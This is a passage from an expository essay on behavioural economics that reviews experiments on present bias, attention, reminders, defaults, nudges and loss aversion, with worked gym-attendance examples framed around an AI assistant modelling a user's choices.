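Attendance among members who book ahead helps to decide between these possibilities. If 15 per cent of members are inattentive and the rest are impatient, 69 per cent of those who book without an explanation will go, compared with 80 per cent of those who book with one. If everyone pictures the future dimly, 77 and 79 per cent will go. The experimenters could also count how many times each member who gets the explanation goes in twenty evenings. If there are two types, a few members will go about nineteen times and most about five times. If everyone is alike,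 the counts will cluster around seven.

### When an explanation changes nothing

If attendance stays at 23 per cent after the explanation, the measurements of belief can show whether it is reasonable to conclude that the members are impatient. Members who already knew the benefits could not have learned anything from the explanation, so ignorance of the benefits isn't what keeps them at home. They may be impatient, but they may also dislike the gym or have a problem that the explanation didn't mention.

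Members who didn't believe the explanation will barely change their estimates, and members who misunderstood it will fail the comprehension check. The experiment doesn't show how either group would respond to facts they understood and accepted.

Some may avoid the explanation, like the man with the letter from the clinic. If half the inattentive members never opened it, the average effect on inattentive members would fall to about 37 points, and an 11-point rise would imply that 30 per cent of the gym is inattentive. Comparing readers with non-readers wouldn't solve this, because people who choose to read about exercise may also be keener to go to the gym. The experimenters could require everyone to read the explanation, but the result might then overstate the effect of a message that people are free to ignore.

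Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. Haaland and colleagues give the example of telling people where they stand in the income distribution, since some will have guessed too high and others too low. Suppose the gym's members are all equally impatient, but half think a session brings 7 units of health and half think it brings 9. Before the explanation, the first half go 14 per cent of the time and the second half 35 per cent. Once they learn that the true figure is 8, they all go 23 per cent of the time. Every member's belief has changed, but average attendance has only fallen from 25 to 23 per cent.

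### When people respond to a fact they already knew

Attendance may rise because members learned something, because the explanation drew their attention to something they already knew, or because they wanted to please the experimenters. Conlon (2025), in *Inattention, Information Provision, and (Failures of) Revealed Preference*, measured the effect of attention with an induced-preference task, in which the experimenter sets the value of each option.

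Conlon recruited 590 people online. Each made 80 choices between two options, and one choice, picked at random, determined a bonus. Option A paid a sure sum, about 40 cents on average, plus a lottery that paid $1 or $2 if five dice added up to 12 or less. Option B paid the total value of some pennies, nickels and dimes and three coloured boxes. A box was worth 20 cents if it was the participant's favourite of three colours, 10 cents if it was the second favourite and nothing if it was the third.

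Since boxes and coins counted only for their value in money, an extra 10 cents in either should have had the same effect on choices. Instead, people responded more than twice as strongly to the coins. Ignorance of these values can't explain the difference, because the 74 per cent of participants who could give the value of every coin and every colour showed much the same pattern.

After the first 20 choices, most participants began to see a message about one part of option B, such as a reminder that 12 pennies add 12 cents. Conlon told them that he had picked the part at random and that it was no more important than the others, and he checked that they understood this. Without a message, an extra 10 cents in that part made people 7.4 percentage points more likely to choose B. With a message, it made them 12.5 points more likely, a 69 per cent larger response. Among people who knew all the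 values, the response was 77 per cent larger with a message, so the messages worked mainly by directing attention.

Much of this attention came from elsewhere. People became about 10 per cent less responsive to everything the message didn't describe, and these losses added up to 75 per cent of the gain.

The messages also raised the proportion of people choosing B by 2.2 percentage points, although the news in them was neutral on average. Conlon infers that people had been treating the parts they didn't attend to as worth nothing. In the gym learner's model, by contrast, a person who doesn't look into something relies on her prior belief about it.

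The last 20 choices tested the effect of bad news. On average, participants thought they had a 27 per cent chance of winning option A's lottery, but the true chance is about 10 per cent. Learning this should have made option A less attractive, but a message with the true odds made people 5.1 points *more* likely to choose it. A message that mentioned the lottery without giving the odds made them 9.1 points more likely to choose it. The bad news therefore lowered demand for option A by about 4 points, but the reminder that there was a lottery raised it by more.

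The same thing could happen at the gym. Suppose an impatient user thinks a session brings 9 units of health, but gives this belief only 80 per cent of its proper weight when she decides. Going seems worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 9 − 6 = −1.68, and she goes 16 per cent of the time. Her assistant tells her that the true figure is 8, and she gives it full weight. Going now seems worth 0.6 × 8 − 6 = −1.2, so she goes 23 per cent of the time, even though she has learned that exercise does less for her than she thought. An assistant that saw only the rise in attendance might conclude that she had underestimated the benefits.

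To separate the two effects, the experimenters could do as Conlon did and send some members a reminder that contains no new fact. If the reminder works as well as the explanation, the members already knew what the explanation told them but weren't paying attention to it. They might then need more reminders, because in Conlon's experiment the effect of a message lasted after the message disappeared but vanished when a message about something else replaced it.

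### Choosing a better comparison group

The gym experiment has a *passive control group*, which gets no information. Conlon shows that such experiments can give the wrong sign, as the lottery did. With an *active control group*, both groups get different information on the same subject. For example, some members could see one study's estimate of the health benefits, and others a higher estimate from another study. Since both groups are thinking about their health, any difference between them should come from the figures.

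Conlon proves that, if attention is the same in both groups, this design gets the direction of a preference right. The estimated size can still be badly wrong, because the information draws attention to one attribute and away from the others. In his task, boxes and coins were equally valuable, but an analyst would have concluded that people value boxes 47 per cent more than coins using the messages about boxes, and 69 per cent less using the messages about coins.

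Conlon's solution is to run two experiments in parallel, one giving information about boxes and the other about coins, each with an active control group. The analyst then compares how strongly people respond to boxes when told about boxes with how strongly they respond to coins when told about coins. The estimated value of boxes was 10.5 per cent above that of coins, which is statistically indistinguishable from the truth. For people who knew all the values, the estimate's difference from the truth was marginally significant, but the estimate was still much better than the alternatives.

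The method relies on an equal-attention assumption, that people attend equally closely to whichever of the two attributes the information describes. Conlon could test this because he had set the values himself, but at a gym nobody knows the true values in advance.

Two parallel experiments could still help detect present bias, one varying what members hear about the health benefits and the other what they hear about the effort. A present-biased member with a β of 0.6 would respond only about 0.6 times as strongly to a unit of health as to a unit of effort if she decided tonight, but equally strongly to both if she decided a day ahead. If health were instead harder to keep in mind than effort, she should respond less to health at both times.

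None of these designs entirely rules out the possibility that participants wanted to please the experimenter. Conlon doubts that this explains his results, since participants would have had to guess several subtle predictions, and none mentioned such a motive when describing how they chose. He also cites research where openly asking people to change their behaviour as a favour shifted it by only about 0.13 standard deviations. A user may feel more loyalty to an assistant she talks to every day than to an experimenter, so it would be safer to measure her attendance than her promises.

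### Light bulbs and the biases that remain

Some economists use people's choices after an information treatment as a measure of what they really want. Allcott and Taubinsky (2015), in *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, used this approach to study whether governments should ban incandescent light bulbs. Compact fluorescent bulbs cost more to buy but save about $40 each over their lifetime, and many people still didn't buy them.

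In an online trial, 1,533 American consumers chose between fluorescent and incandescent bulbs at various prices. Some then learned about energy costs and how long the bulbs last, and everyone chose again. At market prices, the information raised the fluorescent bulbs' share by about 12 percentage points. On average, it raised the amount people would pay for a fluorescent bulb by $2.30. But many people would still pay considerably more for an incandescent bulb. Allcott and Taubinsky conclude that a lack of information and attention can't by itself justify a ban on incandescent bulbs.

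They treat the $2.30 as the size of the buyers' mistake by assuming that the information was a *pure nudge*, meaning that it informed everyone who was uninformed, drew full attention to energy costs and did nothing else. They call this assumption "perhaps the greatest weakness" of their approach. Conlon's results give another reason to doubt it, because people who are thinking about energy costs may pay less attention to the quality of the light.

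Even if the information was a pure nudge, people's choices could still have been biased. Allcott and Taubinsky say that information plausibly removes false beliefs about energy costs, a failure to notice those costs, and errors that arise because finding out or thinking takes effort. It may not remove a tendency to undervalue savings that arrive in many small amounts over several years. Present bias would also remain. A buyer with a β of 0.6 who fully understands that a bulb will save her $40 still values the saving at only $24. The effect of information therefore measures only the mistakes that information can correct. If gym members still go 23 per cent of the time after a clear explanation, we can't conclude that this is how often they really want to go.

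Allcott and Taubinsky also randomly assigned information and discounts to shoppers in a large home improvement retailer's shops. This time, information had no statistically significant effect on which bulbs people bought, and the results ruled out a rise of more than about 5 points with 90 per cent confidence. The comparison group may already have had some information available in the shop, or the busier setting may have weakened the effect. Users reading an assistant's explanation would also have other things competing for their attention.

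### Learning about one's own impatience

The explanations so far have described the options, such as the drawbacks and benefits of a session. A user who knows all this may still not know how impatient she will be that evening.

Suppose she can make a binding booking the day before, which takes 0.5 units of trouble. A day ahead, a session is worth 1.2 units to her. If she expects to be perfectly patient tomorrow, she thinks she will go 88 per cent of the time anyway, so the booking seems to gain her only 0.12 × 1.2 = 0.14 units and she doesn't make it. If her assistant shows her that she goes 23 per cent of the time, the booking gains her 0.77 × 1.2 = 0.92 units, and she makes it. (This ignores the effect of passing moods on what a session is worth.) The information changes her behaviour without making her any less impatient.

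*Self-Control Awareness and Intertemporal Choice Behavior* (Barcellos and Carvalho, 2012) tested information of this kind on about 3,400 members of an American internet panel. People in the treatment group imagined choosing between an apple and a bag of Doritos, first for next week and then for right away. They then read about an earlier study in which half of participants chose the healthy snack for the following week, but only a fifth chose it for right away. They also read that this difference came from a failure to resist temptation, and that the same failure affects exercise, smoking and saving.

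Everyone then divided $500 between two cheques a month apart, with interest on whatever they left for the second. A few people, picked at random, received real money. When the first cheque was a year away and the interest rate was 0.5 per cent a month, people who had read about self-control chose a second cheque 8 to 16 per cent larger, depending on the estimation method.

The screens gave no facts about cheques or interest rates. Barcellos and Carvalho suggest that people who became aware of their impatience used the division of the money as a commitment device, because they couldn't change it later. The effect was larger among people whose background made them more likely to understand the information. After reading it, only a quarter of the treatment group gave answers that clearly showed they understood self-control problems.

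The result is somewhat surprising because the participants in Fedyk's experiment already knew that other people put things off and still expected not to do so themselves. Barcellos and Carvalho didn't directly measure whether people had changed their minds about their own self-control. The comparison group read nothing, so some of the effect may come from a reminder that saving is important. To check whether participants were trying to please the researchers, Barcellos and Carvalho didn't show some of them the final screen, which said that present bias is often seen as undesirable. These people chose a second cheque that was $8 to $14 smaller than people who saw the screen did, but the difference was not statistically significant. However, the other screens also presented saving as a good intention that people fail to carry out.

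*Why Do We Procrastinate?* (Breig, Gibson and Shrader, 2020) rejects present bias as the only cause of procrastination, based on an experiment that used more personal information. It reports results for 209 students over two weeks. Each Monday morning, the students divided ten short tasks between that evening and Wednesday evening, and on Monday evening they could change their minds. They could also agree to do extra tasks to make their morning decision more likely to count. At the start of the second week, half of them received a neutral summary of how they had moved tasks in the first week and how their actual bedtimes compared with their planned ones.

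If a student was present-biased without knowing it, this summary should make her want more commitment, but she should still put off as much work as before when free to choose. A student who had been too optimistic about her free time should plan more realistically and change her plan less.

Breig and colleagues found both responses. In the comparison group, each task a student had put off in the first week predicted about a third of a task put off in the second. This link disappeared among students who received the summary, which suggests that optimism was part of the problem. For each task they had put off, these students also became willing to do an average of 0.44 more tasks in exchange for commitment, which suggests present bias. In Carrera and colleagues' gym experiment, by contrast, information reduced demand for commitment contracts.

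Among the students who had changed their plans in the first week, Breig and colleagues classified 39 per cent as too optimistic, 25 per cent as present-biased, 21 per cent as both and 15 per cent as neither. These shares are rough, because only about three in ten students had changed their plans, and Breig and colleagues compared each treated student with only one similar student from the comparison group.

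The summary may have worked largely by making students plan less. On the second Monday morning, students who had put off work before and received the summary assigned themselves fewer tasks for that evening. This reduction was about 70 per cent as large as the fall in tasks they put off, though it was less precisely estimated. Students who received the summary also became 13 percentage points less likely to go to bed later than they had predicted, because they either went to bed earlier or predicted more honestly.

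An assistant that judged its success by whether a user keeps to her plan could mistake a smaller plan for better self-control. In the gym experiment, the experimenters should count sessions as well as broken plans, and give one group the explanation of the benefits and another the record of past attendance. If the record leads members to book ahead but has no effect on those who decide the same evening, that suggests present bias. If the record leads members to plan fewer sessions and keep to the plan, they were probably too optimistic about their time.

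## How information, reminders, defaults and commitments change impatient behaviour

Besides giving the gym user information, such as her own record, the assistant could shorten the booking form, remind her at six o'clock, book sessions unless she objects, ask her to decide a day in advance, or hold a deposit that she loses if she stays at home. The table shows what two models predict for each of these. In the first, she doubts that a session is worthwhile and finds it tiresome to check. In the second, she knows that it is worthwhile but is impatient.

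| Intervention | If the cause is the cost of information | If the cause is present bias |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | She goes more often | No change |
| Simplification | She goes more often | She goes more often if it saves her effort today |
| Reminder | She goes more often if the session had slipped her mind | The same, but she may remember and still put it off |
| Default | She tends to keep it, because comparing the alternatives is tiresome | She tends to keep it, because switching is work she can do tomorrow |
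| Choosing in advance | No change | She goes more often |
| Binding commitment | It works if imposed, but she has no reason to want it | It works if imposed, and she may want it if she foresees her lapses |

Several of these should work under either model, so an assistant that saw only the jump in attendance couldn't tell why the user had been staying at home. Suppose she immediately loses 3 units whenever she skips a session. For the impatient user, going is now worth −1.2 + 3 = +1.8 compared with staying at home, and she goes 86 per cent of the time instead of 23. The user who doubts the benefits thinks that going might be 2 units worse than staying at home, but she would now lose 3 units by staying, so she always goes, without checking.

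People's responses to facts and timing, as in the experiment with four groups of gym members, are a more reliable way to tell the two models apart than their demand for commitment.

### Telling people about money they are losing

Many American employers add money, called a match, to an employee's 401(k) retirement account in proportion to what she pays in. An employee may have a good reason to pay in too little to get the full match, since she usually can't withdraw the money without a penalty until she is 59½. Choi, Laibson and Madrian (2011), in *$100 Bills on the Sidewalk*, therefore studied employees older than that at seven companies. These employees could have paid in, collected the match and withdrawn everything. At the average firm, 36 per cent of those eligible failed to collect the full match, losing an average of $507 a year, or 1.6 per cent of their pay.

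Choi and colleagues then used a survey to explain to such employees what they were giving up. Among those who completed it, contributions rose by 0.67 per cent of income, which was not statistically significant. The estimate does not rule out a modest effect. But if these employees were losing the money only because they didn't know about it, most of them should have raised their contributions once they found out.

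Present bias can explain why they didn't, even if the form is only a small nuisance. Let c be the trouble of filling it in and ℓ the money she loses by waiting another day. A naive person who puts the form off until tomorrow loses ℓ, which she discounts by β, but the trouble also moves into the future and shrinks from c to β·c. She therefore waits whenever

c·(1 − β) > β·ℓ

A loss of $507 a year is about $1.39 a day. If the employee's β is 0.6, she puts off any form that takes more than $2.08 worth of trouble to fill in. She makes the same comparison the next day and puts it off again, so she can lose $507 over a year to avoid, say, $10 of trouble, even though she knows all the figures. A patient employee would fill in the same form on the first day.

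Information about borrowing has changed behaviour somewhat more. A payday loan is a small loan that the borrower repays, with a fee, from her next wages. Many borrowers renew it repeatedly. Bertrand and Morse (2011), in *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases, and Payday Borrowing*, randomly varied what customers of an American payday lender read when they took out a loan. One version showed the total fees in dollars over several months next to the cost of borrowing the same sum on a credit card. Customers who saw it borrowed about 11 per cent less often over the next four months.

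These customers had just agreed to a fee, so they already knew what one loan cost. The new information was mainly the total cost of several loans, and the result fits the evidence that people struggle to add up amounts over time. Most of the borrowing remains unexplained. Some borrowers may be impatient, and others may need the money within days.

A third trial tested a one-sentence prompt that contained no facts. Aliaev and Kiss (2025), in *A One-Sentence Nudge Against Present Focus*, asked 210 first-year management students in Budapest to choose between 10,000 forints (about €25) immediately and a larger sum in two weeks. Each student made eight such choices, with the later sum rising from 10,200 to 12,000 forints, and ten students received what they had chosen in one of the eight. About half also read the sentence "Think carefully about all the possibilities that money would provide you."

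On average, the students who read the sentence began choosing the later sum at a slightly lower amount, but the difference was not statistically significant. The sentence may still have had an effect too small for the experiment to detect reliably, since the estimated effect was 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations and the smallest reliably detectable effect was about 0.39. Forty-three students never chose to wait, even for a 20 per cent return in two weeks. Some of them may not have been paying attention, or may have followed a rule of always taking the money now.

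Aliaev and Kiss contrast their result with an earlier experiment by Faralla and colleagues, who labelled the immediate sum as coming "with a penalty" equal to what the person would give up by not waiting. That label did make people more patient. They could have worked out the penalty themselves by subtraction, so either the label saved them the subtraction or the word "penalty" put them off. The first explanation involves an information-processing cost, while the second looks more like loss aversion.

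### A default that a lottery chose

Employers often get better results by changing what happens to people who do nothing. In *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018) tested why, in an experiment with 949 employees of Roshan, Afghanistan's largest mobile phone operator. Each employee got a new mobile savings account that started by taking either 5 per cent of their salary or nothing, chosen at random. Employees could change the rate at any time to any figure up to 10 per cent. In a separate random draw, each employee was assigned a bonus from Roshan of nothing, 25 per cent or 50 per cent of what they had saved after six months.

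The table gives the proportion of employees who were saving two months after the launch.

| Roshan's match | Default of 0% | Default of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 48% |
| 25% | 27% | 71% |
| 50% | 57% | 86% |

On average the default raised participation by 40 percentage points, about as much as a 50 per cent match did.

A default can work because people take it as advice, but employees at Roshan knew that a lottery had set theirs. Almost nobody who changed rates chose 5 per cent, and most of those who opted in chose the maximum. Switching was also easy, since employees only had to call, visit or write to the personnel department, and surveys showed that most of them understood the account.

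Blumenstock and colleagues then texted a random group of employees their current rate and the number to call to change it. Six out of 224 changed their rate. Phone surveys about the account, which might also have reminded employees of it, prompted three out of 441 to switch. By then, forgetfulness was evidently not keeping employees at their default.

A third intervention did better. A member of the personnel department offered 469 randomly chosen employees a telephone consultation, which included help working out how much they would save at different rates. Of these employees, 54 changed their rate, and 47 of those 54 had asked for the calculation. Blumenstock and colleagues infer that working out what to save takes mental effort, which impatient people keep postponing.

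The consultation is weaker evidence for this than it appears. The employees who asked for the figures may already have meant to change their rate. The call also let them switch on the spot, so it spared them another call as well as the calculation. Removing either task would lower c in the inequality above. A naive employee with a β of 0.6 acts once the trouble of acting falls below one and a half times what she loses by delaying another day. Simplification can therefore end a delay that present bias helped to cause, even though she remains as impatient as before.

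To test for present bias separately, Blumenstock and colleagues randomly offered the consultation either immediately or a week later. If mental effort alone deterred people, the date should hardly matter. Seventy-three per cent accepted an immediate call and 79 per cent a later one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Employees whom a separate test had classed as present-biased responded about 18 percentage points more to the delay than the others did, but this result was no longer statistically significant with controls for a full set of other characteristics.

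Present-biased employees were also more likely to stay at their default. An employee with a β of 0.67 was about 9 percentage points more likely to do so than one with a β of 1.36, who gives the future extra weight. This relationship remains after controlling for salary, education and scores on a short reasoning test. But present bias explains only about 1 per cent of the variation between employees, and it was measured with choices about money, where difficulty with the calculation can look like impatience. The experiment provides good evidence that effort keeps people at a default, and more tentative evidence that present bias magnifies the effect of that effort.

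When the six months were over, Roshan stopped all matching and asked every employee whether they wanted to save from then on, so nobody could stay with a default by doing nothing. Among employees who had started at zero with no match, only one in 161 had opted in during the first two pay periods. When asked directly, 34 per cent said yes. They may have learned about the account from colleagues in the meantime, but it is hard to believe that 99 per cent of them had originally considered saving and decided against it.

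Employees also seem to have learned something from the default. Those who had started at 5 per cent were 10 percentage points more likely than the others to continue saving. In surveys they reported feeling more financially secure, and 71 per cent said they were not too short of money to save, compared with 64 per cent of the others. They may have discovered that they could manage on slightly less. If so, a default can correct a false belief through experience, without any explanation. Similarly, if an assistant booked a few gym sessions for a user and she then carried on by herself, it couldn't tell whether it had overcome her impatience or shown her that the sessions were better than she thought.

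Blumenstock and colleagues could not establish whether employees saved more overall. They found no evidence in their surveys that people had cut other savings to pay into the account, but the data were too imprecise to rule it out.

### Forgetting makes procrastination worse

Text messages did little at Roshan, but many tasks go undone because people forget them. The economist Keith Ericson showed in *On the Interaction of Memory and Procrastination* (2017) that forgetting and present bias also interact. A person who puts off a task has more time to forget it.

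Alice, who is naive about her β of 0.6, again has nine days to do a task that takes 1 unit of effort and brings a benefit of 2. Suppose she has a 5 per cent chance each night of forgetting the task for good. This lowers the apparent value of working tomorrow from 0.6 to 0.57, still well above the 0.2 from working today, so she waits until the last day as before. The chance that she still remembers the task then is 0.95⁸, or 66 per cent. A patient person with the same memory would finish on the first day.

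A reminder on day nine would solve the problem, since Alice does the work when she can't delay any longer. If she were reminded on day two, she would postpone the work again and might have forgotten it by day nine. An assistant with an information-cost model would have no reason to delay the reminder.

Ericson also found that a better memory can harm a present-biased person, because she acts sooner when she fears forgetting. Suppose finishing a task is worth 4 units, and Alice knows she has a 25 per cent chance of forgetting it each night. Working today is worth 0.6 × 4 − 1 = 1.4 to her, and waiting seems to be worth only 0.6 × 0.75 × 3 = 1.35, so she does the task immediately. If she expects reminders to cut the nightly risk to 10 per cent, waiting seems to be worth 1.62. She now puts the task off every day, and her chance of finishing falls from certainty to 0.9⁸, or 43 per cent. Reminders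 she didn't expect would not make her delay.

A patient person can make up for a poor memory by setting reminders. In Ericson's model, a present-biased person may not set them, because setting one is itself a small task that she can put off until tomorrow.

### Whether people know what a reminder is worth

Rational inattention assumes that people manage their attention well. If a user hasn't asked for reminders, a learner that models her as rationally inattentive must infer that their benefit to her would be less than the bother of receiving them. *Is Attention Produced Rationally?* (Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to test this assumption.

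Suppose a person gets a bonus r for completing a task, which is also worth b to her for its own sake. She chooses the probability μ that she will remember it, and remembering costs her effort K(μ). The most she can expect to gain is

V(r) = max over μ of [(b + r)·μ − K(μ)]

If the bonus rises by a small amount, V rises by μ times that amount, because she collects the increase only when she completes the task. She may also try harder to remember, but near her best choice the extra effort offsets the extra benefit. Reminders change K and therefore the μ she chooses. If she completes the task 80 per cent of the time with reminders and 50 per cent without, an extra dollar of bonus should raise what she would pay for reminders by 80 − 50 = 30 cents.

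The test allows for people who find reminders annoying. The annoyance lowers what they would pay for reminders by the same amount at every bonus size, so it doesn't affect how much more they would pay as the bonus rises.

In *Is Attention Produced Optimally?*, Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2023) recruited 2,306 people online and promised them a bonus of $3 to $12 for completing a survey that would open between two days and six weeks later. Participants said how much they would pay for three reminder emails at each combination of bonus and delay, and the researchers assigned the emails partly at random.

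When the bonus was $3 or $4, reminders raised completion by 29 percentage points, but an extra dollar of bonus raised what people would pay for the reminders by only 7 cents. When the bonus was $11 or $12, reminders raised completion by 16 points, and an extra dollar raised what people would pay by 2 cents. Across all conditions, Bronchetti and colleagues estimate that people underestimated the effect of reminders by 84 per cent.

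Some of the findings fit rational inattention. Reminders had a larger effect after long delays than after short ones, and a smaller effect when the bonus was large, presumably because people then made more effort to remember on their own. The participants seem to have responded sensibly to the stakes without understanding how much help they needed.

Present bias could be part of the explanation, since a naive person expects to complete the survey as soon as it opens. It can hardly explain another of their experiments, in which 1,465 people looked at a picture of 100 sums and judged whether more of them were right or wrong. They answered on the spot, so they had nothing to postpone. Some could pay for a version with only ten sums, which improved their accuracy by 19 percentage points. An extra dollar for a correct answer should therefore have raised the amount they would pay by 19 cents, but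 the increase was 10 cents. Others could pay for pictures in which the right answer was more obvious, which improved accuracy by 26 percentage points, but the extra dollar had no detectable effect on the amount they would pay.

Practice did not correct the error. In a second round, the increase was about 3 cents in both groups. For the shorter pictures, this was a significant fall from the first round, mainly among people who had learned that they did at least as well in that round on the long version as on the short one. They seem to have inferred too much from a few lucky answers.

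A third experiment, with 1,373 current and former students of an online coding course, produced results in the same direction. A tool that scheduled three lessons a week in their calendars helped them complete more lessons. They responded too weakly to the stakes when deciding whether to use it, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out that they valued it correctly.

An assistant therefore shouldn't treat a user's failure to ask for reminders as proof that she wouldn't benefit from them. It could offer reminders for a trial period and compare her behaviour with and without them. Even then, a few good weeks without reminders might convince her that she doesn't need them.

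### How large the effects usually are

Reminders, defaults and simpler presentation are *nudges*, which change how options are presented but leave the options and their prices almost unchanged. *The Effectiveness of Nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) pooled more than 200 studies of nudges and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which is considerable for such cheap interventions. Changing the structure of a choice, for example by setting a default, worked better on average than providing information.

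But researchers are more likely to publish a study when it finds an effect, so an average of published results tends to be too high. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No Evidence for Nudging after Adjusting for Publication Bias*, reanalysed the same data with a correction for this bias. The average effect fell to 0.04 standard deviations (range of uncertainty 0 to 0.14). Results still varied widely between studies, so some nudges may work well even if the average one does very little.

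Such corrections depend on assumptions about which studies are missing. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) avoids much of this problem by using the complete records of two American organisations that run nudge trials for government agencies, 126 trials in all. The average nudge in these trials raised the target behaviour by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute most of the gap to selective publication.

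The gym learner's forecast that a clearer explanation will raise attendance from 23 to 96 per cent looks absurd next to these figures, but an average over tax letters, canteen layouts and pension forms can't show which mechanism is at work in a particular user. The 40-point effect at Roshan comes from a randomized trial of a strong default, and the small effect of most reminder letters is no reason to cut it to 1.4 points.

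### Nudges designed around the cost of looking

If the effort of examining information does explain a person's errors, a designer can calculate in advance which nudge would help. Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths (2023) do this in *Optimal Nudging for Cognitively Bounded Agents*. They model a person who examines one piece of information at a time, with a little mental effort for each, and stops when another look is unlikely to be worth the effort. A nudge changes what she sees first or how much effort it takes to look. For example, she won't check the fees on an account if checking would gain her 30 cents on average but take effort she values at 50 cents. She will check if the designer reduces that effort to 10 cents' worth by putting the fees in bold at the top of the page.

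The framework covers three kinds of nudge: defaults, suggested alternatives and highlighted information. It predicted how each would affect participants in games where they had to uncover what the options were worth, and it could also construct helpful nudges automatically. For an assistant that helps people compare insurance policies, this would improve on designing nudges by trial and error.

In these games, though, hidden values were the main obstacle to a good choice. The impatient gym user already knows the values that matter to her. A designer who used the framework to help her would make the benefits of exercise easier to see, and she would stay at home as often as before. The three kinds of nudge that the framework covers do not include deadlines, early bookings or deposits.

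### Changing the steps of a task

Computer scientists have also studied how to guide an impatient person who knows every cost. In a model by Jon Kleinberg and Sigal Oren, a task is a network of steps, each with a cost, that lead to a reward. The person counts the cost of the next step in full and multiplies later costs and the reward by β. He takes the first step of the route that seems to have the lowest total cost, then compares the remaining routes again. He gives up if even the lowest total seems higher than the discounted reward.

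Belova, Dementiev and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent*, ask how someone else could add or remove steps in a present-biased person's project so that he does a particular piece of work on the way to finishing it. In their example, an engineer is building a document-analysis system and will receive a reward of 36 when it is finished. Because his β is 0.5, the reward feels like 18 while he is working. Every route begins with a step that costs 10.

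| Route | Steps after the first | Cost as he sees it at the start | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut with little testing | 2, then 10 | 16 | 22 |
| Simplified version | 8, then 8 | 18 | 26 |
| Thorough version with a full evaluation | 10, then 10 | 20 | 30 |

He chooses the shortcut. His manager wants the evaluation, but if she only forbids the shortcut, he does the simplified version, which seems to him just worth the effort. The thorough version still seems to him to take more effort than the reward is worth.

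So she also adds a small step, costing 1, that leads from the end of the simplified version's first step into the thorough version. The engineer starts the simplified version as before. After its first step, continuing seems to cost 8 + 8/2 = 12, whereas switching to the thorough version seems to cost 1 + (10 + 10)/2 = 11, so he switches. The remaining work then seems to cost 10 + 10/2 = 15, still less than 18, so he completes the evaluation.

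The manager gave him no new information. Her changes work because he reassesses each step when he reaches it. If she had shown him the whole route at the start, it would have seemed to cost 10 + (1 + 10 + 10)/2 = 20.5, and he would have refused it.

He is also worse off, because the new route has a true cost of 31 for a reward of 36, while the shortcut would have cost him 22. The manager has a legitimate interest in a tested product, but an assistant that rearranged a user's tasks in this way would need to be sure it was serving the user's aims. The same method could also help someone finish a task she wants to complete but keeps abandoning.

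Belova and colleagues' results are mathematical, and they did not test the method on people. They prove that finding the smallest set of changes is computationally hard in general, even for networks with a simple, almost tree-like shape. The problem becomes manageable if the routes in such a network also have only a few different total costs.

The method also depends on a correct behavioural model. Suppose the engineer's β is 0.49 instead of 0.5, so the reward feels like 17.64 to him. Once the manager has removed the shortcut, the work for the simplified version feels like 10 + 0.49 × 16 = 17.84, and he gives up before he reaches the step she added for him. If she had left the shortcut alone, he would have finished the system.

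## Whether loss aversion survives a full understanding of the choice

Deadlines and early bookings can help a user who procrastinates, but they do little for one who turns down good offers for fear of losing. Suppose a user can bet on a coin flip that wins her $12 or loses her $10. On average she gains 0.5 × 12 − 0.5 × 10 = $1. If she gives losses 2.25 times the weight of gains, the bet is worth 0.5 × 12 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 10 = −5.25 to her, and she refuses. She would refuse at any loss weight above 1.2.

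A learner that attributes errors to information-processing costs gives the bet its average value of $1. It infers that the user refused because weighing the two outcomes took too much effort, and predicts that after a clear statement of the odds she would accept 73 per cent of the time, assuming her moods vary as much as the gym user's. A loss-averse user who already understands the odds would accept about one time in 200, with or without the explanation.

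Economists disagree about which of these users is more typical. Some think people who refuse such bets mind losing more than they enjoy winning, and others think most of them misjudge what the bet is worth.

### Bets with the risk taken out

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, compared bets with payments that look like bets but carry no risk. The same method underlies the "shrunk" payments that he, Enke and Graeber used to study delay. He described each bet as 100 boxes of money. For the coin flip, 50 boxes would hold $12 and 50 would hold −$10. In the ordinary lottery, the experimenter opens one box at random and pays what is inside. In the lottery's *deterministic mirror*, the experimenter opens all 100 boxes, adds up the contents and divides by 100. The mirror of the coin flip pays exactly $1, so anyone who turns it down gives up a dollar.

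In the main experiment, 184 people recruited online valued twelve lotteries and their mirrors. To measure loss aversion, Oprea fixed the possible loss at $10 or $15 and raised the possible win in steps of $2 until the participant preferred the bet to nothing. In the lotteries, people weighted losses 1.5 to nearly 2 times as heavily as gains, which is like requiring a possible win of $15 to nearly $20 before risking $10. They were almost as demanding with the mirrors, where holding out for more could only lose them money. By one measure, loss aversion was 80 per cent as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries.

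In the lotteries without losses, people valued a 10 per cent chance of $25 at more than its average of $2.50, and a 90 per cent chance at less than its average of $22.50. They made the same errors in the mirrors, about 97 per cent as strongly. Economists usually explain these errors by *probability weighting*, a tendency to treat small chances as larger than they are and large chances as smaller, but the mirrors contain no probabilities.

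The same people tended to show these patterns in both settings, with a correlation of 0.62. If the patterns came from a taste for or against risk, we would expect people to show them in lotteries but not in mirrors, and only 14 per cent did. Oprea concludes that the patterns are largely mistakes, which people make because it takes effort to work out what a lottery is worth. The arithmetic doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, because using 4 boxes instead of 100 made little difference. He suggests that people avoid the effort of setting the problem up properly and rely on a rough impression.

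He leaves open the possibility that some people are truly averse to losses. Loss aversion was somewhat stronger in the lotteries than in the mirrors, which may reflect a real dislike of losing, although risk might also just make a problem harder. When 113 students played for five times the stakes, loss aversion in the mirrors was only 54 per cent as strong as in the lotteries, so a real dislike of losing could explain a larger share of the loss aversion in the lotteries.

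Oprea doesn't expect a statement of the average to change people's choices much, so his account gives the information-cost learner less support than it might seem to. Telling someone the average value of a mirror solves the whole problem, but with a lottery she must still work out how much risk she is willing to bear. He cites three studies, published between 1969 and 2020, as evidence that showing people such figures has little effect on how they value lotteries. A refusal may therefore come from the difficulty of the choice and still persist after an assistant states the average, which is the explanation it is most likely to give.

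### Who understood the mirrors

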